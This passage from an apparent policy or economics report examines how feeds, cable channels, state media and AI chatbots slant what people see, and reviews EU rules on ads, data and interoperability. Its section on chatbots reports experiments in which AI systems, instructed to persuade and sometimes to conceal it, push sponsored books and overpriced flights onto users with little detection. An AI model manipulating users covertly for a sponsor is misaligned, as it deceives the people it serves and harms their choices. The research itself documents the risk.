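Both teams deliberately shaped attitudes, as a sponsor would, but towards a goal that many users might welcome. A ranking that favoured one candidate could affect use very differently. Much also depends on what the ranking removes. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experiment that hid toxic posts also reduced ad impressions. A platform might therefore lose more revenue by calming debate for a sponsor than by making it angrier.

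### Political ads before the 2020 election

Political ads come closer to a sponsor's purchase, because campaigns pay for them. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political ads with other ads in the feeds of a randomly chosen subset of these users. Facebook users who kept their political ads saw an average of 23 a week, nearly three times as many as the average American saw on television in the last 60 days of earlier campaigns.

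Removing the ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization, turnout, donations or views of the candidates. The results rule out an effect on Trump's favourability larger than 0.024 standard deviations, a fifth of the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on their index. Platform use barely changed either. Facebook users without political ads engaged slightly more with political content (0.02 standard deviations), but the difference wasn't significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

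The effects were small partly because the ads mostly reached people who already agreed with them. About 81% of the presidential ads that Democrats and Republicans saw on Facebook favoured their own party, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. Ad auctions make supporters cheaper to reach, as in the coffee example, but the campaigns seem to have wanted to reach supporters anyway. Most of the ads went to people the campaigns had identified from their own data, such as lists of names or visitors to their websites. Only 26% of presidential ads were meant to persuade, while 46% were meant to raise donations. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of what the same money could have done if the campaigns had spent it on reaching opponents.

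The ads cost about $25 per thousand displays, so even a tiny effect could justify buying them. Allcott and colleagues' best estimate is 14 net votes per $1,000, or roughly $70 a vote, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 30 votes per $1,000. They cite an estimate of about six votes per $1,000 for television ads.

A person who switches candidates counts as two net votes, so on the best estimate each convert cost about $140. A campaign willing to pay that much could exceed even the higher threshold in the weighted game, which is about $115 a quarter for each extra supporter. But the ads may have converted nobody, so the true cost per convert could be far higher. The results are also consistent with the ads raising enough in donations to cover their cost, in which case a campaign might keep advertising even without converts.

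### Sponsored answers from chatbots

The largest effects come from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. A random fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026.

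Salvi and colleagues also asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
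| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so position alone had very little effect. The instruction to persuade produced the increase, and it worked about equally well with all five models. Labels reduced the effect by less than the study could reliably detect, though the labelled version ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one, so that comparison is less clean than the others. Hidden persuasion was weaker, but people still picked sponsored books at nearly twice the rate they did with the search page.

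Besides praising the sponsored books, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about each of them on average, and added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the chatbot criticized the alternatives. But the chatbots picked their own tactics, so it isn't certain that these tactics caused the choices.

An earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), also found that chatbots could shift product preferences unnoticed. Zhuang, Chen and Wan (2026), in *Monetizing the Conversation*, found that ads written into a chatbot's replies made people remember the brand, though few recognised them as ads.

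After choosing a book, participants in the study by Salvi and colleagues could swap it for $1, and between 61% and 70% of each group did. Because most people in every group preferred the dollar, the test can't show much conviction about the books. Salvi and colleagues do see a sign of real conviction in the result, since people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else.

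When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

The platform might lose users because of that reaction, but each person took part in only one session, so we don't know whether they would have returned. In the short run, people rated the chatbots more highly than the search page. *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots with no ads, unlabelled ads and labelled ads among 179 people. Participants found answers with ads less trustworthy when the ads were labelled. A platform that discloses its sponsors may therefore lose some trust without protecting its users much.

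The evidence is more favourable to the platform when ads stay separate from the answer. OpenAI (2026) said in March that its test of ads in ChatGPT had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures. In the four experiments of *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users of AI search preferred a full service with ads, and the ads didn't reduce how much they searched. Like the Facebook ad experiments, these tests address only whether ads bother users.

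Chatbot users can also resist sponsored recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier test in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The follow-up tested four short requests that a user could add. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The test involved no human shoppers, and users who don't suspect anything have little reason to add such a request.

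Salvi and colleagues' 61% also applies only to people who had to choose a book. *Straight to the Product* (2026) tracked real shoppers after an AI assistant's answer named a specific product, with no sponsor involved. About 2% of these answers led to a visit to the product's page within a day. That was a hundred times the usual rate, but a sponsor would still reach far fewer buyers per conversation than the book experiment might suggest.

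### Why the effects differ so much

People hold some opinions much more firmly than others. Seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed changed people's views on Ukraine and the Trump investigations but not their party loyalty, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take longer to shift. Most of Salvi and colleagues' participants had no strong attachment to any book in the catalogue. Political ads may likewise do more where voters know less about the candidates. Allcott and colleagues compare their estimate of 0.35 votes per thousand displays with an estimate of 23 from a study of Mexican local elections, which tested Facebook ads about incumbents' performance. The Mexican estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero, but the difference is in the expected direction.

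It is less clear whether longer treatments have larger effects. Stray and colleagues altered feeds for six months and moved feelings about the parties no further than Piccardi and colleagues did in one week, although the two teams changed different things. Neither experiment shows how long the effects last, because Piccardi and colleagues gave their final survey the day after the experiment ended, and Stray and colleagues gave theirs while the altered feeds were still running. A sponsor who wants votes in November needs to know whether a shift in September will last. There is little evidence that it might, apart from the new accounts that X users followed.

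How far a system moves people depends heavily on whether it is meant to persuade them. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbot was instructed to persuade, the share of people choosing sponsored books rose from 27% to 61%, although the kind of books and the layout stayed the same. The experiments that switched people between algorithmic and chronological feeds tested systems that choose posts largely for engagement. They did not measure how far those systems would move opinions if an owner set out to do so, and their null results are not evidence that an owner would fail.

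Finally, nearly all of these experiments changed what a few people saw, but not what the people around them saw. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects, because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking. Such a change could also drive away more users, since their friends would have a reason to leave too. Stray and colleagues also could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

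## A measured case: slant in television and online news

The experiments on social media feeds left open how much of its audience a platform loses by slanting what it shows. For cable television, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated both the votes a channel's slant wins and the viewers it loses. Their paper, *Bias in Cable News*, covers CNN, Fox News and MSNBC over the American presidential elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008.

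### Channel numbers as a source of chance

Fox viewers vote Republican more often than other people, but many of them would do so anyway and watch Fox because they agree with it. To separate influence from agreement, Martin and Yurukoglu used the channel's number, which affects how much people watch for reasons unrelated to politics. Fox News might be on channel 25 in one town and channel 65 in the next, and people who flick through the channels tend to stop before they reach the higher numbers.

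Channel numbers varied largely by accident. Fox News and MSNBC launched in the mid-1990s, when local cable systems were upgrading their equipment and often numbered new channels in the order they joined. Fox did not have better positions in places that had voted more Republican in 1996. Its cable position also didn't predict how much satellite subscribers in the same area watched it. Those subscribers resemble their neighbours with cable, but use a single national line-up.

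Moving Fox up the line-up by one standard deviation, or roughly 14 places, added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week and raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among the people who watched more because of the move. The estimate was clearly above zero when Martin and Yurukoglu compared areas within the same state, but not within the same county. The estimate for MSNBC was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

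A cable line-up is a crude ranking, and a channel's position in it affected viewing, as an item's position does in a feed. Being ten places earlier in the line-up gained Fox about 1.7 minutes of viewing a week, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Bias in cable news*, a summary by the same two researchers.

### Why influence peaks and then falls

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model that places every viewer and channel on a scale from left to right. They positioned the channels by comparing their transcripts with the language of members of Congress. In 2000, for instance, "death tax" was a Republican phrase. They also estimated how much to stretch the scale to fit what people watched and how they voted.

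Two things happen in the model. People prefer channels close to their own position, so the chance that someone watches a channel at all falls by about 2.5 percentage points at a distance of one unit and 10 points at two units, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. (Fox and MSNBC were 4.3 units apart in 2008.) People also drift towards what they watch. For someone who watches a single channel, the position after a year is

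(old position + 0.052 × hours per week × channel's position) / (1 + 0.052 × hours per week),

plus a random shock. An hour a week therefore moves her about 5% of the way to the channel, which makes her a little more likely to watch it the following year.

A simplified calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what this means for a channel that wants to persuade. Take a viewer who would watch a channel at her own position with a probability of 50%, and who watches for a fixed time if she watches at all. Her expected shift is then proportional to the channel's distance from her multiplied by the chance that she watches:

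| Distance from the viewer | Chance that she watches | Distance × chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 47.5% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 2.6 | 33% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 27.5% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.40 |

The channel has its largest audience where it has no influence. Its influence peaks once it has lost a third of that audience, and this fraction is the same for any starting probability and any sensitivity to distance. After that, it loses more influence by driving viewers away than it gains over those who stay.

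In the full model, viewers have different political views to begin with, and the first to leave a slanted channel are often those it could persuade most. Watching three more minutes of Fox News a week in 2008 raised the chance of voting Republican by about 1 percentage point for a centrist or a typical Democrat, but by less than half a point for a typical Republican.

### Ratings, votes and the slant Fox chose

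For each channel, Martin and Yurukoglu calculated which slant would have maximised its ratings and which would have maximised the vote for the party it leaned towards, holding the other two channels' slants fixed. The ratings-maximising slant was centrist for all three channels, and CNN was close to it. After MSNBC adopted a more liberal format in 2006, it was well to the left of its ratings-maximising slant, but not as far left as the slant that would have won the Democrats the most votes.

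Fox's slant was far to the right of the one that would have maximised its ratings, and close to the one that would have maximised the Republican vote. Moving to the centre would have added about 5 minutes a week to its average viewing in 2000 and 35 minutes in 2008, on a base of about 60 minutes. By 2008, Fox was forgoing more than a third of the viewing time it could have had. Most of the extra viewing would have come from people who didn't watch Fox at all.

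In 2008 Fox was slightly beyond even the vote-maximising slant. An owner who cared only about ratings and votes, whatever weight they gave each, would not choose that slant, because a small move towards the centre would bring more of both. Either the estimate is a little off or Fox had some other reason for its slant.

Profit is one possible reason for a slant that loses viewers. Martin and Yurukoglu point out that a smaller audience can be worth more to advertisers if it contains more of the people they want to reach. Cable companies also pay channels for the right to carry them, and they may pay more for a channel that is unlike the others. These fees made up 64% of Fox's revenue in 2015. So the lost viewers don't prove that the owners gave up money to influence votes. In the weighted game, by contrast, every visit was worth the same.

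Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that without Fox on cable, the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 percentage points lower in 2000 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. CNN had a bigger and broader audience, and they estimate that it could have moved the 2008 result by 18.6 points by switching from the best slant for one party to the best slant for the other. A single owner of all three channels could have moved it by 28.9 points. These figures deserve more caution than the 0.3 points, because they extend an effect measured on differences of a few minutes a week to everything people watched over several years.

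### One peak or two

Martin and Yurukoglu also simulated 10,000 viewers over ten years, with the channels' slants fixed at their 2008 values. At the start, opinions had roughly a single peak. By the end there were two, one at Fox's position and one between CNN and MSNBC.

Without the taste for like-minded news, opinions kept a single peak. Fewer people held extreme opinions, because everyone now watched some news from the other side. But the whole population moved to the right, because Fox was further from the centre than its competitors and so shifted opinions more, and left-leaning viewers no longer avoided it. In this model, people's habit of avoiding channels they dislike splits the population, but it also limits how far the most slanted channel can move the average opinion.

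The split was small, raising Martin and Yurukoglu's measure of polarization from 0.279 to 0.286. The House of Representatives of 2003–04 scored 0.446 on the same measure. They write at one point that cable news can account for all of the increase in polarization among the American public, but in their conclusion they write that it explains about two thirds. The simulated rise of 0.0066 is larger than the rise of 0.0042 per decade in survey data, but the survey trend is so uncertain that it could be zero.

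### A government that needs an audience

A government that uses the news to win support faces the same problem as a partisan owner. *Government Control of the Media* (Gehlbach and Sonin, 2008) models a government that runs a television station and wants citizens to take an action, such as attending a rally, that benefits them only if conditions are good. The station always reports good conditions truthfully, but when conditions are bad it claims they are good with probability β, the station's bias. Citizens know β, and each watches only if the news is informative enough to be worth the time.

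Suppose, with invented numbers, that conditions are good one time in four. Taking part costs 1 and returns 3.5 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. Without any news nobody takes part, because the average return is only 0.875. The model then gives these results, compared with honest news:

| Bias | Change in audience | Change in participation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | −18% | +18.9% |
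| 25% | −30% | +22.5% |
| 50% | −60% | None |

Participation is highest at a bias of 25%. At 50%, the station persuades a larger share of its viewers, but so few remain that its overall effect is about the same as with no bias.

A government that also wants advertising revenue stops earlier. Its best choice is

β = (ψθ(r − 2) − γ) / (2ψ(1 − θ)),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here θ is the chance that conditions are good, r is the return, ψ is the value the government puts on participation and γ is the size of the advertising market. In the example, a γ of 0.15ψ lowers the bias from 25% to 15%, and a γ above 0.375ψ makes honest news the best policy.

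If the station has a private owner, the government must pay him for the advertising revenue he loses. Bias would stay the same if he received the payment in full. But some of the payment may be lost, for example because the government has to disguise it. If half is lost, the bias in the example falls from 15% to 5%. An owner with a cause therefore slants the news more than an equally determined outsider who has to pay the owner to do it.

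In the model, growth in advertising makes both public and private stations less biased. Petrova's study of nineteenth-century American newspapers, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The roots of independent media* (2007), offers some historical support for the private case, as it links higher advertising revenue to more independent papers. But a larger advertising market also gives the government more reason to seize a private station, because it can then keep the revenue and stop paying for influence. Gehlbach and Sonin think this happened in Russia, where advertising revenue in television, radio and newspapers grew sixfold between 1999 and 2007 while press freedom declined.

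Castañeda and Martinelli (2017) study a broadcaster whose only goal is profit and which sells both advertising and political influence, each of which drives viewers away. In their model, viewers' tolerance for each depends on their wealth, so selling more of either changes both the number and the wealth of the viewers who remain to hear the political message.

### Do audiences leave?

After the state-controlled company Gazprom took over the Russian channel NTV, the channel's share of viewers fell from 17.9% in 2000 to 12.6% in 2001. But the new management also forced out NTV's best-known journalists, and much of its newsroom moved to a rival, so Gehlbach and Sonin's figures can't show how many viewers left because of the slant.

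*Demand for Online News under Government Control* (Simonov and Rao, 2021) provides a better test. It combines 3.9 million articles from Russian-language news sites with the browsing records of about 285,000 people between 2013 and 2015. State outlets gave little space to protests, the opposition and corruption, and described the Ukraine crisis in the government's terms. The study compares quiet days with days that had a lot of politically sensitive news. If readers came for the slant, they should have turned to state outlets most on the days with the most sensitive news.

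About 59% of readers preferred more coverage of protests and corruption, and 55% preferred a less pro-government account of the Ukraine crisis. Yet, apart from how the outlets covered these topics, 88% were more attached to the state outlets than to the independent ones.

The state outlets therefore lost very little by slanting their news. They had 15.6% of a market that includes people who read no news. Simonov and Rao estimate that they would have had 17.9% if they had covered sensitive topics as the independent outlets did. The slant reduced their audience by about 13% and their advertising revenue by at most $15.6 million a year. The Russian government spent $1.21 billion on subsidies to mass media in 2015, although that covered far more than news websites.

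Much of the attachment came from recommendations and from news unrelated to the government. State outlets received about a quarter of their traffic from Yandex, which ran the country's largest news aggregator, Yandex News. Independent outlets received 15.5% of theirs from Yandex. On days without sensitive news, state outlets had an estimated market share of 14.3%. That share drops to 10.2% if Simonov and Rao exclude visits that began on Yandex, and to 9.2% if they exclude visits that began with non-sensitive articles, such as celebrity news. Once on a site, readers often continued to other articles, including political ones. Even on days full of news about protests and corruption, readers who wanted more of that news gave state outlets nearly a third of their attention.

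These comparisons don't prove that Yandex or celebrity news caused the attachment, and Simonov and Rao found little evidence that the government could directly manipulate Yandex's referrals at the time. The readers they studied could also turn to independent news sites, which are now largely censored in Russia, according to Columbia Business School.

Viewers reacted more visibly in Italy, where public television news moved to the right under Silvio Berlusconi. They changed what they watched, which shifted the news they saw back towards the left. In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, Durante and Knight (2012) found that this offset a significant part, but not all, of the change in content.

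Viewing barely changed after the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner of local television stations in the United States, bought 14 more in 2017. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain compared these stations with others in the same markets, using transcripts from 743 stations in all. After the purchase, coverage of national politics rose by about a quarter, mostly at the expense of local politics, and its slant moved to the right by about one standard deviation, according to The Journalist's Resource. The fall in viewing was small and not statistically significant. A Stanford article by Andrews (2019), *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant*, describes the stations as moving right "even as the stations lost viewers", which makes the loss sound more certain than it was.

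The comparison with competitors in the same town makes it unlikely that Sinclair was simply following local taste. It is less clear why so few viewers left. Many people watch local news for the weather, crime and sport, and a station can keep its name and presenters when its owner changes. Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues later studied purchases by the three largest television groups in *Media Consolidation* (2024). All three groups gave more time to advertising during local news and changed the coverage substantially, though not all in the same direction, and viewers again hardly responded.

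### When every user can get a different slant

A television channel has to choose one slant for viewers whose initial opinions are far apart, whereas a personalised feed can choose one for each user. If viewers form three equal groups, at −1, 0 and 1, and a channel wants to move them all to the right, its best position under the simplified calculation above is about 2.4. That is too far from the group at −1, many of whom stop watching, and too close to the group at 1, who hear little that is new to them.

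A feed could instead stay 2.6 units to the right of every user. It would keep the same average audience, a third of all users, and move opinions 17% further. This advantage would grow if the groups were further apart. The feed could also keep adjusting as each user's opinion moved, whereas a channel that followed some of its viewers to the right would lose others.

Slant is also harder to see in a feed than in a broadcast. Gehlbach and Sonin assume that every citizen knows how biased the station is. They find this most plausible for broadcasters, since everyone can watch the same programme. People don't routinely see each other's feeds. If a bias of 25% went unnoticed in the rally example, the audience would not shrink, and participation would rise by 75% instead of 22.5%.

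But hiding the bias can also hurt the government. Once people have tuned in, a station with a hidden bias always gains by exaggerating a little more. Citizens who understood this would expect it to report good conditions every day and would stop watching, just as the shoppers in Lee's model ignored a slot that went to the highest bidder. A platform can therefore profit from hidden slant only while its users trust the feed more than they should. That could last a long time, since viewers of Sinclair's new stations hardly reacted to a change that was visible on air.

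People use social networks largely for friends and entertainment, much as Russian readers came to state outlets for celebrity news. A slant that affects only political posts leaves most of that content unchanged, so users may tolerate it too. But a network funded by advertising lacks carriage fees like Fox's to make up for a smaller audience. If users spend less time on it, its revenue should fall more directly, unless those who leave are the ones advertisers value least.

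Researchers would also find it harder to measure the slant of a feed. Martin and Yurukoglu could read transcripts of what each channel broadcast to everyone, but a platform has no single transcript. Even an average over many users could mislead, because a feed that leaned right for some undecided voters and left for some committed ones could look balanced.

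## What could change the balance

Whether a platform gains by promoting a sponsor's item depends on how much the sponsor pays, whether users notice, and how easily they can go elsewhere. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed ways to change each of these factors, but few of their proposals were designed with opinion shaping in mind. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules.

### Labels and limits on paid messages

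The Digital Services Act is mostly meant to help users notice attempts to influence them. Under Article 26, a platform must mark every ad clearly, say on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, and give the main reasons the user is seeing it. Article 27, which also covers unpaid recommendations, requires a platform to explain in its terms and conditions the main criteria of its ranking and why some matter more than others. An owner who told the ranking team to favour a cause would therefore arguably have to disclose that preference, even though the favoured posts wouldn't count as ads.

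Labels disclosing payment made little difference to what people chose in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. Readers can learn from such a label that somebody paid, but not what they would have seen without the payment.

Article 26 also bans ads targeted with profiles built on sensitive data, such as political opinions. This ban could limit a campaign more than a label does, because a platform may win fewer supporters when it can't tell the types of user apart. But the ban covers only ads, not the ranking of unpaid posts.

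Disclosure may work better through journalists and rival campaigns than through individual users. Very large platforms must keep a public archive of the ads they have shown. The European Commission has begun to enforce this, and its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million for X, was partly over the ad archive. The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access to data, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*.

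An archive can reliably show who is paying only if the platform knows. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. It wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for example by verifying advertisers. Meta can still contest the preliminary finding. If the finding is confirmed, the Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $15.5 billion if Meta's annual revenue were four times its third-quarter revenue.

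The EU went further on political ads with Regulation 2024/900, most of which began to apply in October 2025. It requires political ads to carry a label that names the sponsor and leads to details of the spending and targeting. It allows targeting only with data that people have separately agreed to provide for that purpose. Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political ads in the EU rather than comply, so rules meant to expose payments for political influence removed the legal way to make such payments on their platforms.

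A withdrawal of this kind affects sponsors unequally. In the weighted game, the sponsor whose item had broader appeal gained even when its competitor paid too, so it loses when both payments stop. Little-known candidates may also lose, since they have few followers to reach for free. However, removing political ads from American feeds in 2020 had no detectable effect on voters. The larger worry is that sponsors will pay influencers instead, where the same rules are harder to enforce, or that there will be less paid content to counter a platform owner's slant.

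### Taxes on advertising

Several governments tax digital advertising, mainly to raise revenue. Austria introduced a 5% tax on online advertising in 2020, and Maryland adopted one in 2021 with rates from 2.5% to 10%, depending on a company's worldwide revenue. France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom introduced broader taxes of 2% or 3% on digital services, which cover advertising or platforms funded by it. In 2025 Germany's culture minister proposed a 10% levy on large platforms.

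A tax changes the payment side, but for opinion shaping it matters which payments it covers. In the weighted game, a platform compares what it earns from an extra supporter with what it earns from an extra visit. If both come from advertising, a flat tax reduces them in the same proportion and the platform's choice stays the same. At l = 0.7, where the sponsor has to pay $5.50 a quarter for each extra supporter, three other cases look like this with a 5% tax:

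- If visits earn subscription money and only the sponsor's payment is taxable, the sponsor has to pay about $5.80.
- If visits earn taxable ad revenue and the platform's owner has a cause, the owner pushes once a supporter is worth about $5.20 to him, because the lost visits now cost him less.
- If the tax applies only to payments for political persuasion, the sponsor again has to pay about $5.80, even on a platform that earns the rest of its money from ordinary ads.

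So a general tax could slightly encourage an owner's slant, though it could still help users in other ways. Acemoglu and colleagues argue for a large tax to move platforms away from misleading ads and towards subscriptions, but these rates may be too low for that. Platforms can also pass the tax on to advertisers, as Google did by adding a 5% fee to ads shown in Austria. If advertisers then buy less, users may see fewer ads, but the platform would not necessarily favour one sponsor over its users any less.

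The third version would address the problem more directly. Legislators would have to decide which messages count as political persuasion, which is difficult, though the EU's political advertising rules already contain a definition. Trade pressure may be the greater obstacle. Canada withdrew its digital services tax in June 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States.

### Europe's dispute with Meta

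A paid plan without ads lets users avoid one form of influence. Meta introduced such a plan for Facebook and Instagram in Europe in November 2023. Users had to either pay or agree to let Meta combine their personal data for advertising.

The dispute that followed is about data rather than persuasion. The Digital Markets Act regulates seven very large companies that the EU calls gatekeepers. They must get consent before combining personal data from different services, and must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) explains that the choice Meta gave users broke these rules because it did not include such a service. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025.

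Meta has appealed. It argues that the Commission misjudged the ad-free option, misread an earlier court ruling and ignored the views of data protection authorities, according to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025).

In November 2024, before the fine, Meta added a free option with less personalised ads. After further talks, it promised to present the choice more clearly from January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) called this the first such choice on Meta's social networks and said that officials would examine how many people took it up. In its compliance report, Meta (2026) said the option went far beyond what the law requires. It also promised that users would no longer be able to dismiss the choice screen from March 2026.

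Consumer groups disagree. BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation, makes several complaints about the new design:

- Users first choose between paying and seeing ads. Only those who choose ads learn that a less personalised version exists.
- People who pick that version get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing. BEUC argues that having less data gives Meta no reason to add them.
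- The screen probably preselects whatever applied before, which for most people was personalised ads.
- Meta describes the benefits of personalised ads without mentioning how it tracks people to provide them.

The old design helps explain why the preselected option matters. After users chose to see ads, a screen told them they were "all set", although the choice between the two kinds of ads came later. BEUC thinks it highly likely that the vast majority never reached that choice. The new version drops the screen. The European Commission notes that a significant share of users refuse consent on Google's and Microsoft's services, where the companies simply ask for it. This suggests that low uptake at Meta wouldn't prove that people don't mind.

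Meta has a financial reason to resist. In October 2025, it warned investors that further changes to the less personalised ads could significantly reduce its European revenue (Meta, 2025). Its worldwide advertising revenue was 26% higher a year later, but that figure doesn't show what happened in Europe.

Limiting data could either discourage or encourage opinion shaping. Less data makes it harder for a sponsor to reach the people it wants to convert. But if ordinary ads earn less per visit, the platform also loses less when a paid message drives someone away. With invented numbers, if less personalised ads halved the value of a visit, the payment needed at l = 0.7 would fall from $5.50 to $2.75. The better defence of the EU's rule is that it gives people control over their data, which holds whatever the rule does to opinion shaping.

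Subscribers to the ad-free plan still get a ranked feed, and an owner who wants to promote a cause can slant it as easily as a feed with ads.

### Easier ways to leave

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. This lets users leave the personalised feed without leaving the platform, and it reduces the platform's ability to treat the two types differently.

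But a feed without profiling can still contain paid or slanted recommendations. In case B of the urn model, the best way to promote item 1 is to show it to everybody, which requires no profiles. The 2020 experiments with chronological feeds are also discouraging, because people used Facebook and Instagram less but their political attitudes did not detectably change. People may have to give up a good deal of what they enjoy to avoid an influence that has already affected which accounts they follow.

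Letting users choose among several rankings might drive away fewer of them than is usually feared. In a study by Stray and colleagues, alternative feeds barely changed daily use, but participants didn't pick the rankings themselves, and most users might never look for a different one. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds that anyone can select. The Digital Services Act requires platforms that have several options to make switching easy, but it doesn't require them to accept outside rankings.

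Leaving altogether is harder because friends stay behind. The Digital Markets Act lets users take their posts, likes and other data with them or send them to another company, but this doesn't move their friends. Google's tool can deliver new data every day, week or month after a single request, and Meta merged its download and transfer tools into one in August 2025. More than 40 companies, mostly small ones, had built services on such data by April 2026, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

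Interoperability would do more, because users who could follow and reply to people on other networks could leave without losing contact with friends. The Digital Markets Act already requires it for large messaging services. By March 2026 one outside service, BirdyChat, could exchange messages with WhatsApp in the EU, and a second, Haiket, was in advanced testing. In April 2026 the European Commission decided it was too early to extend the requirement to social networks. An outside study had found greater technical difficulties and limited demand from users and businesses. Demand is hard to judge for something few people have used, but the Commission has a point that the messaging rules are too new to show whether interoperability works.

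The weighted game gives an idea of how much easier exit could be worth. Suppose that on some visits users have no real choice and divide evenly between the two platforms, and that on the others they follow Nadkarni and colleagues' rule. With a user worth $16.50 a quarter and h = 0.9, a sponsor would have to pay at least this much per extra supporter:

| Visits without a real choice | l = 0.7 | l = 0.2 |
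| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | $0.80 | $8 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $21 |
| 25% | $3.30 | $46 |
| None | $5.50 | $115 |

Cutting the share of captive visits from 50% to 25% roughly doubles the price of influence. The price rises by the most dollars where users strongly dislike the sponsor's item. The calculation assumes that the other platform offers something better, so making it easier for users to leave would raise the price little if every available platform took money from the same sponsor.

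Regulators have also begun to question how platforms keep users. In July 2026 the EU preliminarily found that features of Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). Removing such features could make it easier for users to leave. It could also reduce the time they spend there, leaving the platform less revenue to lose when it pushes an unwanted item.

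### Checking the ranking from outside

Auditors might find a slant that users can't see, which would let users respond to it. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and lets approved researchers request data to study risks to society. The Digital Markets Act also requires gatekeepers to submit independently audited descriptions of how they profile consumers. X's fine shows that platforms don't always provide the access the law requires.

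Detecting a slant depends mostly on collecting enough posts. Gauthier and colleagues found that the shares of conservative posts in X's two feeds differed by 2.5 percentage points. If posts were independent draws, an auditor would need about 3,300 from each feed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The real number would be larger because posts in one person's feed resemble each other.

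This would not show that anybody had paid for the slant. An auditor needs the platform's own predictions to tell a paid slant from an unintended one. Suppose the grocery app's stated policy is to rank coffee only by how likely each customer is to like it. Customers who prefer brand 2 like it 70% of the time and like brand 1 only 60% of the time. If the app predicts a 60% chance that they will like brand 1 but still shows it to them first, something other than predicted likes must be affecting the order.

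The app could hide this by raising its prediction for brand 1 above 70%. But then the prediction would be wrong, and an auditor could check it against what customers did. About 170 displays would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 70% and 60%, if the auditor compared items in similar positions, since people respond more to whatever is at the top.

More subtly, a platform could choose a goal that happens to favour the sponsor, such as long comments instead of likes, and then predict it honestly. It could also show auditors a cleaner system than the one users get. Researchers can guard against this by collecting real feeds through browser extensions, but catching a goal that favours the sponsor requires somebody to ask why the company chose it. Proving that there is no hidden payment is harder still. Meta describes a similar difficulty under a different rule, which forbids it to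 use certain data from businesses. It says its controls have to "demonstrate a negative".

Audits may benefit some platforms. The subscription service in Drugov and Jeon's model, for example, would gain from promising unbiased recommendations, and an outside audit could make that promise credible. An owner who values a cause above revenue lacks this reason to cooperate with auditors.

### Software agents that compare platforms

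If software compared platforms for users on every request, users might not need to notice a slant or bother to leave. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent have studied markets in which a user's agent sends each request to several platforms and compares what they offer.

Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, using language models for every role. They built requests from the histories of real Amazon customers shopping for musical instruments, video games or sports equipment. For each request, six platforms each offered one product with a description, the agent picked a shortlist of three, and a simulated shopper bought one or none. The main measure was how often the shopper bought the target, a product the real customer had later rated highly.

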